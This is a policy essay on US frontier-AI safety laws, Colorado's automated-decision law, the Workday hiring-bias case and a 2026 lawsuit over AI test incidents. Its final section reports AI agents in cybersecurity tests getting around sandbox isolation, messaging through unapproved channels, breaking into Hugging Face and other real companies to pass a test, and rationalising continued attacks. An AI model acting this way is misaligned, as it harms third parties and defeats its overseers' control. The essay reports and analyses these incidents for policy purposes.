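A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased parameters from theft. The company chooses its own thresholds and tests. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state's law explicitly requires any specific test. A company can be penalised for breaking its own framework, which gives it some reason to keep its promises vague.

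California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the model's languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The intended uses are listed only to inform readers, whereas in the EU a system's intended purpose can determine whether it is high-risk. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

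Some risks arise before a model has any customers, because developers use their own models to write code and run experiments. California therefore requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's records law.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition covers only incidents that have already caused harm. The theft of a model's parameters, for example, doesn't count if nobody is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count before it harms anyone, but only if the deception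 happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or their managers about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

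Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties (a later section covers California's lawsuit against OpenAI). The penalties apply only to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. A start-up that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the Act sets no civil penalty if it fails to.

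### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The original would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and most of the changes brought it closer to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

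All three laws use the same compute and revenue triggers and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The main differences are:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Large developers |
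| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large developers must register their owners | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour period for reporting a safety incident begins once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred, so the developer can't wait for a full investigation. The Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In California, a state department can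 only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and payment for the audit can't depend on its result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report. The audit tests whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework. A developer could therefore pass by carefully following a weak framework, much as Boeing and the FAA followed the established process when they certified MCAS.

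Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. OpenAI has endorsed this approach and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

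### Hospitals and banks that use the model

In all three states, whether any duties apply depends on the model, and how many apply depends on the company. How a customer uses the model affects neither. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, notes that California's and New York's laws bind only model developers, while SB 1047 would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

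A hospital that uses a frontier model to recommend drug doses has no duty under these laws, and neither does a bank that uses the same model to decide on loans, because neither trained the model. A vendor that fine-tunes the model for the bank probably has no duty either. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power it has used or intends to use, and the lending vendor in the earlier example added only 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

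The developer's duties would do little to protect the patients or borrowers. If a faulty update made the hospital's software recommend a fatal dose for 60 patients, the deaths would be numerous enough to count as a catastrophe under the laws. But a dosing mistake doesn't involve help with a weapon, a crime or an escape from control, so the developer wouldn't have to address it in its safety framework. A wrongly refused loan is even further from the definition. The statutes leave in place other laws that apply to the hospital and the bank, such as negligence and fair lending rules.

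### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted legislators to go further and make the company the main trigger for regulation. Their paper appeared in July 2025, before any of the three laws was in force. It deals only with the most advanced general-purpose AI and leaves open how to regulate narrower systems, such as those that process insurance claims.

They reject use as the main trigger partly because a system might defraud or blackmail the person using it, and it makes little sense to put the safety duty on the likely victim. They also doubt that legislators can foresee how people will use such general tools. Texas bill HB 1709 shows how broadly a rule based on use might apply. On their reading, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm determines who sees the ad. A court might well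 have rejected that reading, but the employer would have had to take the risk.

They also object to using dangerous capabilities as the trigger instead of a compute threshold. A developer that looked for such capabilities and found them would acquire new duties, so developers would have a reason not to look, even though the public depends on them for most of what it knows about these risks.

The main argument is that much of the risk lies in what a developer does as a whole. A foreign state might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build its own models. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such sabotage. Models can also be more dangerous together. For example, a developer might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that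 has it. Testing each model separately could miss what they can do in combination.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe service risky overnight. Like banks, developers provide a continuous service, and they keep changing their models after release, so a regulator needs to watch the company. It could require regular disclosures, which would avoid arguments about whether an update is a "new" model.

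Their sample trigger, research spending of more than $1 billion a year, would cover different companies than the states' revenue test does. A start-up with no sales that spends $2 billion a year on research would be fully covered under the spending test but would have only the basic duties in the three states. A retailer with $10 billion in revenue that spends $200 million training one frontier model would be a large developer in all three states but exempt under the spending test. Spending is probably the better measure of which companies are working at the frontier, while revenue is probably the better measure of which can afford to comply.

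### Three difficult cases

Neither approach covers a small company with a powerful distilled model. Suppose the company uses the student model from the earlier example, whose training took 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and earns $20 million a year. The training compute is about 3% of the states' threshold, and the company spends far less than $1 billion. As first introduced, New York's bill counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. But most of the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, so this company would still have escaped them. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer, though they recommend making critical infrastructure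 harder to attack.

A company-based rule could cover the same student model if a large developer had made it, which is a practical advantage of the company trigger. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly too small for that bill to cover. SB 53, however, would not require a large developer's safety framework to cover the student model, because the framework applies only to models above the compute threshold.

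Under the state laws, publishing a model's parameters counts as deploying it, so a frontier developer that publishes them must also publish a transparency report. A large frontier developer must include its risk assessments in the report, and its framework must describe how it reviews such assessments before deciding to release a model. These duties have much less effect after the release. Someone who removes the safeguards with a little fine-tuning uses too little computing power to count as a frontier developer. The original developer must report critical incidents it discovers, but may never learn of those involving copies. A company-based rule could require closer scrutiny of the decision to publish, but wouldn't cover the people who download the model.

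The state laws can unnecessarily cover a large company whose model is harmless. Suppose a carmaker with $50 billion in revenue trains a general-purpose model to answer drivers' questions. The laws don't apply if training takes 10²⁵ operations, but if it takes 2 × 10²⁶, the carmaker has all the duties of a leading AI developer, even if the model turns out to be mediocre. The spending test would exempt the carmaker if the project cost $300 million, but it would cover a company that spent $1.5 billion on a series of equally mediocre models.

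That mistake does little harm if the company only has to publish documents. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power plants. Inspections that strict would be hard to justify by a company's budget alone.

### A FINRA for AI

In 2026 several people proposed that AI developers help regulate themselves, as American brokers do through FINRA. Thomas (2026) recounts how the idea spread in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. He suggested it in April, and Google published a version in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body with federal supervision. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC.

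In Thomas's design, every American developer with a model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations would have to join the body, and the supervising agency could later replace this threshold with a capability test. The body would write safety rules, which would take effect only if the agency approved them. It would also inspect developers and test models before release, including those meant only for internal use. Most board members would come from outside the industry. If the body failed to write a rule that the agency had requested, the agency could write its own.

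Thomas argues that such a body could work faster than a government department and pay engineers around $1 million a year, which Congress would not allow for civil servants. He also sees a private board as better protection from political pressure, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Under his plan, American organisations could deploy a foreign open-weight model only if it was on a register of tested models, and they would have to attest that they had not weakened its safeguards. A hospital that ran such a model on its own computers would presumably have a duty that none of the state laws imposes.

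An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against giving one body so much power, because blocking a model's release could cost a company billions of dollars. The Constitution limits how far Congress can give such power to a private organisation, so a federal agency would have to supervise the body closely, which would bring the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The essay notes that securities regulation developed this way. Exchanges had wide freedom to govern themselves after 1934, but in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. More recently, a federal appeals court found at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

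Cato would instead have several specialised private bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject. A cybersecurity body might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and a biological risk body to the health department. Decisions to punish a company or stop a release would stay with the government or need its prompt review. This would make better use of existing expertise, but a model that evades human control doesn't clearly fall under any existing agency.

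Both plans also depend on tests that are less settled than those in finance. FINRA can check whether a broker's system blocks an order above a set limit. An AI body would have to decide which test results make a model safe enough to release, and developers have an interest in the answer. The independent board majority in Thomas's plan would help with that conflict of interest, but the board would still need reliable tests.

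### Federal bills

In September 2026 Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal AI bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, as the White House had recommended in March. The negotiators had not published a text by 14 September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. New York's and Illinois's laws will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress or a court intervenes.

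## Decisions about people: Colorado's law and the Workday case

The state laws on frontier models apply only to the companies that train those models, so they don't help a job applicant whom a ranking tool wrongly rejects. In 2024, Colorado's legislators addressed harms like this one with a broad law on AI in decisions about people. They replaced it with a narrower law in 2026, before anyone had enforced the original. In the Workday case, a federal court in California has been considering whether much older civil rights laws already apply to the company that sells the tool.

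### The 2024 Act and its replacement

Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It was among the first comprehensive state laws on AI, according to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*. The Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. An employer using a ranking tool would have needed a risk-management programme and an annual impact assessment of the tool. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes these duties as close in spirit to those in the EU's AI Act.

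Critics called the Act complex and burdensome. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025, so they moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis convened a working group to draft a replacement. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the Act. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily barred enforcement on 27 April. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the Act over the summer.

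Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law and its repeal of the old Act both take effect on 1 January 2027, so the old duties may have formally been in force since 30 June.

The new law has no duty of reasonable care and doesn't require risk programmes or impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains. What remains is mostly duties to inform people and keep records. An employer could fulfil all of them without testing whether its tool rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. Discrimination is still illegal under other laws, and complying with SB 26-189 is no defence to a claim under them.

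The xAI lawsuit could also delay the new law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported in October that the litigation was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. But xAI challenged the 2024 Act, and it would presumably have to show that the narrower law has similar legal faults.

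### What "materially influence" means

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and produces an output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The bill's duties apply only when a business uses the technology to "materially influence" a "consequential decision". These are decisions about access to education, jobs, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services, or about the terms on which people get them.

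The definition of "materially influence" has two requirements. A tool's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trifling one. It must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people, or by narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

The 2024 Act set a lower bar, under which an AI system only had to assist with a decision and be capable of altering it, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. A regulator could often have judged that from the tool's design, but the new test also requires knowing what happened when people used the tool.

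An interview-scheduling tool shows how the definition works. The law excludes routine scheduling as long as it doesn't materially influence who is eligible or selected. A tool that finds a free hour for each of 25 candidates already chosen is therefore outside the law. If 40 candidates qualify and the tool fills the 25 available slots by itself, it determines whom the employer will meet, and the exclusion probably no longer applies.

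The second tool ranks applicants. Suppose 300 people apply and the recruiter opens only the top 30 applications. The ranking has settled the outcome for the other 270, so the law clearly applies. The tool would be harder to classify if the recruiter read all 300 applications before looking at the ranking.

The third tool summarises each applicant's file for a manager, who almost always makes the decision the summary seems to support. The law excludes tools that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise or present information for human review. This exclusion doesn't depend on how much the manager relies on the summary. If the tool leaves out a relevant qualification and the manager rejects the applicant for lacking it, the summary has changed the outcome, but the tool may still be exempt. The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks at least requires that the system not materially influence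 the decision.

The attorney general could argue that a tool doesn't "solely" summarise if its text ends with "strong match for this role", because that is a recommendation. He might also argue that the exclusion doesn't cover hiring decisions, because the enacted wording refers to human review "of administrative processing", which might not include them if read literally. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering any tool that only summarises or presents information for a person to review.

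### A presumption of influence

The attorney general must adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, and he may clarify the test of influence. In August his office proposed two versions of the test. Under the stricter one, a factor could count even if other factors mattered more, according to Ogletree Deakins. Under the second, employers would find it easier to show that a tool fell outside the law, according to Byte Back (2026).

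The interim draft of 6 October adopts the second version, as Crenshaw (2026) explains for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information, or that it consistently applied a fixed cut-off. It can also use other evidence recorded at the time.

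The Chamber objects that this confuses correlation with causation. If a trained recruiter reads every application and reaches the same conclusion as the tool, the draft presumes that the tool influenced the recruiter. The more accurate the tool, the more often this will happen. The Chamber also fears that employers will see less reason to pay for human review.

The objection is correct about what agreement proves, but a presumption only determines who must produce the evidence. The employer knows whether its recruiters read the applications, and a rejected applicant has almost no way to find out. An employer with careful recruiters can keep a short record of what they read. This would be more work for a company that handles hundreds of thousands of applications, though such companies are also the most likely to rely on the tool.

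Another trade group, CCIA (2026), prefers the approach in California's rules on automated decisions, which apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. That threshold is easier to apply to a fully automatic rejection, but it would probably exclude many cases in which a person gives the tool's recommendation a lot of weight before making the final decision.

### Duties and the division of fault

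Under SB 26-189, a developer is a business that makes or sells covered technology, so the term includes a vendor that has trained no model. The law also covers makers of components intended for such technology. The main duties are:

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Describes intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and categories of training data; gives instructions for use, monitoring and human review | Tells people that it uses the technology in such decisions, which it can do with a prominent public notice |
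| When the technology changes | Tells deployers about material updates within a reasonable time | No separate duty |
| After an adverse decision | Supplies the information the deployer needs for its notice | Within 30 days, explains the decision, the technology's part in it and the person's rights |
| If the person asks | No direct duty | Identifies the tool, its version, its developer and the data used; explains how to correct wrong data; offers human review where commercially reasonable |
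| Records | Keeps them for at least three years | Keeps them for at least three years |

The duty to announce updates covers changes to a model's parameters that are likely to materially affect its output. A vendor that switches to a cheaper model would probably have to tell its customers, but the law doesn't require them to test the new version.

The law sets a fairly high standard for the human review that a rejected person can request. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the original evidence and must "not default to the system output". The employer doesn't have to meet this standard when it makes the initial decision. Most applicants will probably never ask for a review, so the initial decision matters more.

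The company that trained the underlying model often has no duties under the law. If a vendor builds a general-purpose model into a hiring tool without the model developer's actual knowledge, the law doesn't treat the model developer as a developer of the tool. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require companies in the middle of the supply chain to reasonably obtain documentation from upstream developers and pass it on. But if no upstream developer had to write that documentation, the vendor may have none to pass on.

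The law also requires courts hearing lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination statutes to divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed to the violation. Suppose a vendor designs and sells a tool for ranking warehouse applicants, and an employer uses it to choose managers. If older candidates prove discrimination, the employer remains responsible for its decision, but the vendor isn't liable under this provision because it never intended or offered the tool for that use.

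If the employer had used the same tool on warehouse applicants, the vendor could share the liability. If damages were $500,000 and the vendor bore 40% of the fault, its share would be $200,000. A narrow manual doesn't necessarily protect the vendor, because a court can also look at how the vendor advertised the tool, what its contract allowed and how it configured the product. If the vendor sets up its warehouse tool to rank managers for a customer, that counts as a use the vendor intended.

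A contract clause is void if it makes one company pay for the other's discriminatory acts. However, a vendor that met its documentation duties can ask its customer to cover claims from unintended uses.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a business 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks it can be corrected, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers hiring, lending and housing statewide, so private lawsuits under older statutes may matter a great deal.

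### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known lawsuit of this kind, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of personnel software, in 2023. Companies that screened applicants with Workday's software had rejected him for more than 100 positions. He alleged that Workday's tools had a disparate impact on applicants because of race, age and disability. He didn't claim that Workday was his prospective employer, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

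The federal statutes Mobley relied on define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent. Employers have traditionally decided which applicants to reject and which to consider further. She reasoned that if they delegated that function to Workday's software, Workday was acting as their agent. She rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these statutes, had filed a brief supporting his claims, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

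The ruling came at a stage when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Judge Lin therefore did not find that Workday's tools discriminated, or that employers had in fact handed over their decisions.

On 16 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. The standard for this step is low, and a court looks much more closely after the parties have exchanged evidence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Workday had suggested that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. The court replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

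In April 2025 President Trump directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory of disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs could still use it. In March 2026 Judge Lin held that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate-impact claims, HR Dive (2026) reports. She dismissed the claims under California law but let the plaintiffs revise them. A later ruling allowed those claims to proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

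More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two motions Workday filed on 10 November 2026, which ask the court to break up that group and to refuse a set of nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

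Workday notes that the plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This shows that a rejection by a Workday customer doesn't prove the AI was responsible. It is little evidence either way about discrimination, because most applicants for most jobs fail with or without AI. A useful comparison would show whether older applicants do worse, relative to younger ones, at employers that use the features. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert hasn't analysed age, because the data the parties exchanged don't include it.

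### Liability that follows the screening job

The theory in this case is role-based, although it comes from statutes Congress passed decades before anyone sold such software. Workday's possible liability comes from doing the employer's job. The size of its models and how it trained them don't affect whether it is an agent. A staffing contractor that screened applications by hand could be liable on the same reasoning, but the maker of a spreadsheet probably couldn't, because a recruiter who sorts applicants in a spreadsheet still decides whom to reject.

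The theory also allows a claim against the vendor, which can change the tool for all its customers. An employer may not know how the vendor's ranking works, and suing hundreds of employers separately would be slow. The theory doesn't automatically extend to a developer that supplied the vendor with a general-purpose model, because the employer delegated nothing to that developer.

Differences between models can still matter when plaintiffs try to prove their case together. The lawsuit concerns three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two different companies built them and trained them on different data. Evidence that one feature disadvantages older people doesn't show that the others do, even though they may do similar jobs for the purposes of agency law.

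### How often people follow a recommendation

Colorado's test and the Workday case share the weakness that a business can describe almost any tool as merely helping people decide. Workday told HR Dive that its products help customers manage applications "with a focus on human decision-making". Whether such a description is accurate depends on what recruiters do after they see the output, which a product manual can't show.

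Counting how often recruiters agree with a screening tool isn't enough to show whether they defer to it. Suppose the tool recommends rejecting 90% of applicants, and a recruiter who never sees its recommendations also rejects 90%. Even if the two sets of decisions are unrelated, they will match for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of applicants. If both the recruiter and the tool are good at the job, their decisions will match more often.

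An employer could measure the tool's influence by hiding its recommendations from recruiters for a random sample of applications. Suppose recruiters agree with the tool on 420 of 500 applications when its recommendations are hidden, and on 485 of another 500 when they are visible. Seeing the recommendations would have changed about 65 of the second 500 decisions, or 13%. The employer could describe its recruiters as independent in at most 87% of those decisions, and it would know which kinds of applicants to examine more closely.

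In a similar comparison, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with AI that showed no racial preference, participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Because a person made every final choice, the vendor of such a tool could truthfully say that it only assisted.

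Experienced recruiters would probably follow a tool less often than the participants in the experiment did. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants gave up little by accepting the recommendation, and they didn't have to work with the people they chose. But recruiters who must get through 300 applications in an afternoon may rely on a tool more than the participants did.

People can resist bad advice when they have other information. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Call workers, who could also consider the caller's report and the family's records, were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. This supports the October draft's focus on whether a decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.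 A manager who sees only an AI summary is much less likely to notice a mistake.

Cases under Colorado's law and the Workday case both depend on records that the employer controls. According to Seyfarth Shaw, organisations might need to keep evidence that a person exercised independent judgement, whichever version of the Colorado test applies. An employer could avoid that question by replacing a ranking tool with one that writes flattering or lukewarm summaries, because the exclusion for summaries depends on the tool's task. The attorney general would then have to show that the summaries were effectively recommendations. Changing the tool's label would matter less in the Workday case, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove that employers had handed over the screening.

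The Colorado notice could make that proof easier. Many people who joined the Workday case may not know whether software scored them. From January, an employer that uses covered technology to help reject a Colorado applicant must explain the technology's role and, on request, name the tool. Applicants who don't receive the notice can't sue under the new law, but those who do can use it in a discrimination claim.

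## AI agents that left laboratory tests in 2026

Colorado's law and the Workday case both concern businesses that use software to make decisions about people. In 2026, AI agents that developers were still testing broke into the systems of companies that weren't using them. California has sued OpenAI over one of these intrusions, and the European Commission is considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Authorities in both places have had to work out how far existing law applies to such tests.

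### What happened in the tests

Developers test how well a model can break into computers so that they can decide what safeguards it needs. In a common test, the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. Developers usually switch off the safeguards that would block an attack to measure what the underlying model can do.

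In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped the sandbox in which they were being tested. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents worked around the controls that isolated them, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from that group. Most of the agents already had the right answer and gained nothing from the intrusion, but they had read about the test online and wrongly concluded that the marking required more.

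Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. It went to the police, although its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

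OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems, and Anthropic later added a fourth, from January. Each test's instructions stated the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third stopped once it wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

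Anthropic first thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It changed its view after a longer analysis, concluding that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) blamed a configuration error by Irregular, an independent testing company. Irregular had also supplied the test environments in Anthropic's cases, and it called Meta's incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

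Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions.

| Tester | Models | Who supplied the test environment | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly an internal research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | They worked around the controls |
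| Anthropic (four incidents) | An internal research model, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an early Opus 4.6 | Irregular | An error left the connection open |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | An error left the connection open |
| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 | The institute | The institute allowed it |

### Why product rules had little to attach to

Most of the role-based rules described so far apply when a business uses a system for a job such as lending or hiring. The developers' tests involved no customer or separate deployer, and at least two of the models were never meant for release. Under the AI Act, a hiring tool's intended purpose can make it high-risk, but a research model in a sandbox has no such purpose because its developer is still finding out what it can do.

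Hugging Face was also in a weaker position than a lender or an employer, which can question a software vendor, test the product and refuse to buy it. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and no way of knowing about it, so a duty to inform customers wouldn't have helped it.

Model-based and company-based rules at least identify the developer, but several of their duties begin only at release. California, for example, requires a transparency report when a developer releases a frontier model. These rules also do not cover other organisations that run tests. Irregular's mistake affected models that other companies had trained, and the UK institute is neither a developer nor a business.

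The companies' later experiments suggest that the danger depended on both the model and the test conditions. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. In Anthropic's simulation of a faulty test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Improving either the model or the test environment would have reduced the risk, even without changing the other.

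### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of which mentions AI. One is the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, broadly a condition that harms or endangers many people.

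In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its released models but deliberately omits or removes them while training and experimenting. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict control and constant monitoring. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly.

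Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, which describes the company's response to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

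OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company had cooperated constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

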